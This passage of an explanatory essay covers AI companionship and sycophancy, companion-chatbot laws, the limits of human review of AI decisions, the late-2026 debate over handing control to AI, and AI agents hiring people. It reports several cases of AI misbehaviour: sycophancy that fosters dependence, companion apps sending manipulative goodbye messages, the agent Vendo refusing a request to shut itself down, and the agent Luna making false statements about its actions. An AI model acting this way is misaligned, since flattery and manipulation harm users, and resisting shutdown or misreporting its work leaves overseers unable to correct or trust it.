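According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to an AI companion in short experiments temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. This seems to conflict with the two-week student trial, in which a chatbot did no better than a journal and a fellow student did much better. But in that trial the students had briefly met their human partners in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

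The evidence is strongest that friendly models cause attachment, because Kirk and colleagues controlled how friendly the models were. There is much weaker evidence that chatbots cause lasting loneliness.

### How training can produce reliance

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to excessively agree with, flatter or validate its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When given 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

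Cheng and colleagues had 800 people talk to either a sycophantic model or a more critical one about a real quarrel they had had. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again.

Developers train models on the replies people prefer, so models can learn to be warm and agreeable because people like it. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister can ring her sister, who may be angry, or open an app that tells her she did nothing wrong. Opening the app is easier, but if she puts off apologising for long enough, she may have fewer people to talk to and more reason to use it.

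Ratings from single conversations make this worse. Kirk and colleagues' first-day ratings greatly overstated how engaging people would find the friendly models a month later. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and that this had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

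Warmth and agreement may also be hard to separate. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and her colleagues at Oxford retrained five models to write more warmly. The retrained models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

More recent evidence is less gloomy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the one in their main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do.

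In that experiment, 1,500 people made economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Although the chatbot favoured users' own views, it moved people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together, because it also gave them information they lacked. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. When the researchers made the model even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less.

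The two studies disagree less than they seem to about what users want. Cheng and colleagues compared normal sycophancy with very little, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared normal sycophancy with a great deal. People may like a moderate amount best, just as they became most attached to moderately friendly models. If so, competition won't make chatbots ever more flattering or make them critical. What users want when making an investment decision is also a poor guide to what they want in a family quarrel, where the model has only one side's account and no facts to add.

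Some companion apps use more direct methods to keep people talking. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or confidant, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

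The protests show that some people were attached to the model, but not how many, because contented or indifferent users had no reason to write. Other protesters simply preferred its style or had built their work around it. In 2024, both ordinary and heavy users had already told Phang and colleagues that changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality affected them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that such changes may affect people very differently, depending on the relationship and how the company handles the change.

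Both keeping GPT-4o and removing it risked hurting users who had become attached to it. OpenAI had already had to correct the model's flattery, so keeping it for these users could have prolonged their reliance. Removing it took away something that some of them used to get through the day.

### Character.AI

Character.AI let people create characters and talk to them, and many of its users were children. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with one of its characters, killed himself. Other families sued too. In 2025, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, so the courts did not rule in those cases on whether the chatbots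 had caused the deaths.

The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its business up for sale. The sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected.

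The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) gives the reasons for opposing the sale. Users had talked about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, sometimes with characters that posed as therapists. Under the proposed terms, a buyer could have resold the chats and would not have had to follow the old privacy policy or delete chats on request.

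Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. The new owner will run the service, and adults will keep their characters and chat histories. The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s, but this exclusion may not cover children who registered as adults. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

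### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly responded with rules about suicide, children and disclosure.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; regularly remind users that they are talking to a machine |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Similar safety measures; extra protection for minors; injured users can sue |
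| Illinois's therapy law | In force since August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may help with limited tasks |
| US GUARD Act | Introduced in Congress in October 2025 | Would ban AI companions for minors |
| Chinese rules on humanlike AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Would require providers to watch for emotional dependence and intervene |

Reminders that the chatbot is a machine are unlikely to prevent attachment. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to an AI, and almost half still said goodbye to it. A protocol for suicidal users addresses a much more urgent danger, but it doesn't help someone who is not suicidal and is slowly losing touch with her friends. The Chinese draft addresses dependence directly, but a provider would have to recognize it from conversations, and researchers don't yet agree on how to define it.

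The laws also have to cover general-purpose chatbots, because most British adults who sought support from AI used those rather than services sold as companions.

### Support when no person is available

Many people who use a chatbot for comfort have no therapist or patient friend to talk to instead. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and her colleagues, 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the app, but it would be wrong to dismiss those students' accounts and believe only the accounts of harm.

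Trials of chatbots designed for therapy provide better evidence. In 2025, Michael Heinz and his colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of one called Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks, while the rest waited for access. Among those who used it, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average and symptoms of anxiety by 31%, much larger improvements than in the group that waited.

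The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to beat because people on it get no attention. It therefore can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, or better than a weekly call from a kind volunteer. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in when a reply was unsafe, so the result applies to a chatbot supervised by people.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions another promising result. In a six-week study, a wellness companion app improved college students' wellbeing compared with students who did not get it. Kirk and colleagues found no such benefit, but they tested a general-purpose model not designed for therapy, whereas clinical experts spent years writing example conversations for Therabot. Most people who confide in a chatbot use a product trained largely to please its users.

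### Duties without a person to hold them

A therapist needs training and usually a licence. She has to keep confidences, must not exploit a client's affection, and should work towards the day when the client no longer needs her. If she retires, she should prepare her clients and help them find someone else. If she breaks the rules, she can lose her licence. Therapists earn more from clients who stay, which is one reason these rules exist.

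The rules for professionals who comfort strangers assume that the professional is a person who owes the stranger a duty. Nobody needed to question this while machines could not comfort anyone. If machines had mastered housework first, as Moravec expected, regulators would have had years of experience with machines in the home before people started to confide in them, though they might not have used the time well. Instead, software that hundreds of millions of people had installed for other reasons became able to comfort them, and the companies could truthfully say that they were not offering therapy.

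The cases of GPT-4o and Character.AI involve duties that a therapist would have had. In August 2025, OpenAI gave little warning before withdrawing GPT-4o, which people had confided in, and Character.AI put what people had confided up for auction. Illinois has responded by allowing only licensed people to provide therapy, which preserves the old duties but does not provide a therapist for anyone who lacks one. Lawmakers could instead attach duties to the service, whether a person or a machine provides it. A company would then have to protect users' chats even in bankruptcy, give notice before it retires a model, check whether heavy users are seeing less of other people, and refer anyone in danger to a human. The last duty is the most expensive because it requires staff to be available overnight.

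## Oversight roles that assumed people were the better judges

A rule that a chatbot must refer anyone in danger to a human is based on the assumption that the human will judge the danger better. Many forms of human oversight, in which a person rates, reviews, approves or can stop what an AI system does, also rely on people having some advantage over the machine. Contrary to Moravec's timetable, a machine may now have better judgement than its overseer while still having less manual skill.

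### What each role assumed

| Role | Example | Assumed human advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rating answers in training | A paid rater picks the better of two replies | Recognizing a good answer, even one the rater couldn't have written |
| Reviewing decisions | A caseworker checks an AI's refusal of a disability benefit | Noticing mistakes and unusual cases |
| Approving actions | A manager confirms a payment before an AI agent sends it | Foreseeing what an action will lead to |
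| Stopping a system | An operator shuts down a trading program | Realizing in time that something has gone wrong |
| Acting in the physical world | A shop worker unpacks the stock an AI ordered | Having capable hands, and being able to refuse |

Human raters' advantage over machines has shrunk in several fields. When judging supportive conversations, language models agree with experts more closely than paid lay raters do. Judging a research article takes about as much expertise as writing one. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts checked only the formal statement, and programs checked the proof.

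Approving actions takes attention as well as foresight. If one in 500 of an agent's proposed payments is bad and a manager reviews 100 a day, she sees a bad one about once a week. The psychologist Norman Mackworth found in 1948 that people watching a dial for rare jumps of its hand missed more of them after the first half hour.

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these roles by law. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets public benefits. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot malfunctions, reverse its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

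These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the obligations the Commission proposed to postpone. The final amendments moved the start date for the uses just mentioned from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as toys, the date is August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

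### When review reduces errors

Article 14 does not require an overseer to be more accurate than the machine, but her accuracy determines whether her reviews improve its decisions. Suppose an AI approves or rejects each application for a benefit, and a caseworker reviews every decision. The AI is wrong at rate e. The caseworker corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct decisions. After review, the error rate is (1 − c) × e + f × (1 − e), so review reduces errors only if c × e is greater than f × (1 − e).

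If an AI decides 1,000 applications and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 20 errors. A caseworker who catches half of those errors corrects 10. But if she also overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, she adds about 29 errors, so about 39 applicants get the wrong answer instead of 20.

The same caseworker would help if the AI were worse:

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors after review |
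|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 124 |
| 10% | 100 | 77 |
| 5% | 50 | about 54 |
| 2% | 20 | about 39 |

The caseworker's reviews add as many errors as they remove when the AI's error rate is f / (c + f), or about 5.7%. An office might introduce review when its AI is wrong one time in five, then upgrade the AI every year. Once the error rate fell below 5.7%, the reviews would add more errors than they removed, possibly without anyone noticing, because the caseworker would be doing her job as well as ever.

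When the AI is wrong 2% of the time, she would have to overturn no more than about 1% of its correct decisions, or review fewer cases, to reduce errors. Suppose the AI can pick out the 50 decisions it is most likely to have got wrong, and these contain half of its 20 errors. If she reviews only those, she corrects five errors and adds about one, so the total falls from 20 to about 16. This works only if the AI estimates its own reliability well.

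### When some mistakes cost more

Counting errors treats every mistake alike, but some do far more harm than others. Suppose an AI approves 1,000 prescriptions as safe, but 20 are dangerous. A pharmacist as accurate as the caseworker stops 10 of the dangerous ones and delays about 29 safe ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous prescription does $10,000 of harm on average and a delay does $50. The pharmacist then prevents $100,000 of harm and causes about $1,500. Even if her time costs $5 per prescription, or $5,000 in all, the review is well worth the money, although she makes more mistakes than she prevents.

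Ignoring her pay, review is worthwhile if c × e × M is greater than f × (1 − e) × W, where M is the harm from a machine error and W is the harm from a wrongful reversal. With these error rates, M has to be only about three times W for review to be worthwhile. But review does more harm than good when the wrongful reversal is the worse mistake, such as when a doctor dismisses a tumour that the AI has correctly found.

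Article 14 fits this reasoning fairly well, because it is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not the total number of errors. A reviewer who prevents a few grave mistakes but causes many small ones would serve that purpose.

### People and AI on the same task

In 2024, Ethan Goh and his colleagues tested doctors on diagnostic reasoning. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The cases were written summaries, which suit a language model better than live patients do, but the doctors still gained almost nothing from access to a model that outscored them.

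*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Malone told MIT Sloan, his business school, that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

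The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while people and AI together did better at creating content. The result also depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they reached only 69%, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). In another, people identified birds more accurately than the AI (81% against 73%), and together they reached 90%. People who know a subject well are probably better at noticing the machine's mistakes.

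There was some reason to think the problem was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023.

The follow-up suggests that it has not faded. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, and nearly all of the studies were new. AI agents search for papers, extract the results and add new studies as they appear. By October 26, 2026, they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.35. By the formula used earlier for empathy ratings, a combination would outperform a person alone about 65% of the time, but the stronger of the two only about 40% of the time.

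The loss is less certain than the gain, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. Without the outliers among them, the loss shrinks to 0.20. The comparison also slightly understates how well the combination did, because whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone in an experiment may have been partly lucky. The analysis covers any task on which a person and an AI worked together, so only some of the experiments resemble oversight.

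Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the Riemann case. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, so there is little reason to assume that a doctor's involvement improves the results. Clinical documents improved with AI help, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

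### Following a machine that is wrong

A reviewer who trusts the machine too much catches fewer of its errors, which lowers c. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions least often, but still did so more than half the time.

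The least experienced of these radiologists caught 20% of the AI's errors and the most experienced caught 45%, but they also went wrong on about 20% of the scans where the AI was right. The most experienced would therefore reduce errors only if the AI were wrong on more than about 31% of scans, and the least experienced only if it were wrong on more than half. This is a harsh test, because radiologists can disagree about the exact category of a scan without harming the patient.

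Better machines may make the problem worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found in 2022 that recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. If this is typical, the table of error rates overstates how well review works, because it holds the caseworker's alertness constant as the AI improves.

Distrust also causes mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2023 study in which people gave too little weight to an AI that was right, which raises f. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore help them catch errors but also make them overturn more correct decisions. Letting them question the AI is risky too, since models have proved more persuasive than professional persuaders.

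### Authority, accountability and independent mistakes

Defenders of oversight can reply that it never depended on people being more skilled, because being right more often does not give a person or machine the right to decide. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it, and voters may dismiss a government of experts.

This is a good argument for letting people set an AI's goals, limit its powers and switch it off, but a weaker one for having an employee review every decision. The caseworker changed a right answer to a wrong one for 29 applicants, who gain little from the fact that a human did it.

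Overseers also need to be able to enforce their decisions. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo, an AI purchasing agent, refused during a test when an employee of *Fortune* magazine asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. The magazine's staff were trying to break the agent, so it may have been right to refuse a customer. But someone entitled to stop a system needs a switch that works even if the system refuses.

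Accountability is another reason to involve a person. An applicant can demand reasons from an official, sue her or vote out her minister, but can't do any of these things to a program. The accountable person could be the head of the office, who chose the AI and can change it, rather than the person who reviews each case. A junior reviewer with ten seconds per case can easily take the blame for a system she had no power to correct. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

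The strongest case for keeping people in individual decisions is that they make different mistakes from the AI. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, and a person who hasn't seen its answers is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they disagree 116 times. The AI is right in 98 of those cases, so always following the person would add more errors than it removed. But the other 18 cases include nearly all of the AI's 20 errors. A careful second look at the 116 disagreements could therefore catch most of the AI's mistakes, even though the person is five times as likely to be wrong.

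*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent human and machine judgements often beats either alone. Keeping the judgements independent is difficult, however. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and machines may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. If the person in the example shares half of the AI's mistakes, that half never gets a second look.

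A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first loses much of her independence, as the radiologists did. Most review still works this way because judging every case from scratch costs more. Article 14 comes close to requiring independence for one use, identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but both are checking an answer the machine has already given.

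### The dispute of November 2026

On November 25, 2026, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). The article described a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Some employees expected this to happen and thought that in many cases it should, provided it was safe.

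Supporters of handing control to machines cite self-driving cars. They argue that once an AI has been shown to prevent deaths better than any person can, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Error rates support them for tasks like driving, where people agree on what counts as a mistake, because someone who keeps taking the wheel from a safer car will cause crashes.

Critics answer that each such step makes the next one easier, until people have given up their free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. If he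 is right, people could hand over each decision for a good reason and later be unable to tell when to take one back.

Mills traced the view partly to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and wrote that efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which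 he had mixed views. He also thought people might need to limit how far AI builds its own successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report, which had included Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. These companies all sell products that automate work and have reason to reassure a public increasingly hostile to AI, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will build.

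Amodei and Altman publicly agree on the main principle that AI should not govern. Part of the quarrel comes from confusing a forecast with a recommendation. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but only some of them welcome it.

The harder disagreement is about where a task ends and governing begins. Deciding one application for a benefit is a task, but deciding every application in a country, with no appeal to anyone who can change the rules, is a way of governing, even if the AI is more accurate than a caseworker. Amodei's distinction does not settle such cases. Article 14 leans towards human authority by requiring people to oversee many of the systems that handle them.

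### Are human hands a safeguard?

An AI that people allow to make decisions still needs them for physical work such as carrying boxes, so it can do little in the physical world without their cooperation. But people readily cooperate when someone pays them.

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco for three years. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna runs on a language model and has no body. It found painters for the building work on Yelp, according to the company's account in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. It then advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time workers.

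A second agent, Mona, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with suppliers. "There's no API for a coffee maker," the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg, meaning that software can't operate one directly. The agent therefore hired baristas, who received its instructions through a messaging app.

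Neither agent was a good manager. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and in its first weeks it spent more than $16,000 while making $5,700 in sales. Luna made false statements about its actions and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). But these were mistakes of memory and planning, and the agents were competent at finding people to do the physical work.

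People also still backed both businesses. Andon Labs supplied the money, signed the San Francisco lease, and formally employs the shop's staff on guaranteed pay. When one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. It recommended dismissal only after the company told it to look up the policy, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The worker's protection came from being formally employed by Andon Labs, rather than from Luna's need for someone to do physical work.

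Other agents can find workers without such a sponsor. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, advertises people to AI agents for errands such as collecting a package. By December it listed more than 787,000 profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar examined 303 tasks on the site soon after it opened in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). About a third had arrived through software connections rather than the website, and the median pay was $25. A person may have been behind many of these tasks, but workers could not reliably tell whether their employer was a person or a machine.

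*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that can hire people gains their physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and meeting others face to face. This slightly overstates the case, because a worker, unlike a robot arm, can ask questions, refuse or call the police. How much protection that gives depends on how many people a plan needs.

If an agent wants help with something dubious and each person it asks has a 90% chance of refusing, it still has about an 88% chance of finding one helper among 20 people (1 − 0.9^20). If the job looks more respectable and each person has a 90% chance of agreeing, but the agent needs all 20 to take part, its chance of success falls to about 12% (0.9^20). The need for human help is therefore a fair safeguard against large projects that require many willing people, but a poor one against small tasks that require only one.

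People also need to know what the work is for before they can refuse it. A courier carrying one sealed parcel has no reason to object, whatever the parcel is part of. An agent could also ask people to help without pay, or try to persuade them, though in the persuasion experiments people mostly took small actions they already favoured.

If robots had learned chores before machines learned to deal with people, as Moravec expected, early machines could have done physical work but would have had little ability to recruit anyone. Because the order was reversed, AI agents have to hire people for physical work, and those workers can refuse, at least for now. Workers could better judge when to refuse if the law required an agent to tell them that it is a machine and on whose behalf it is acting. Once capable robots are for hire, an agent could use one instead, and no worker would be there to question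 the task.
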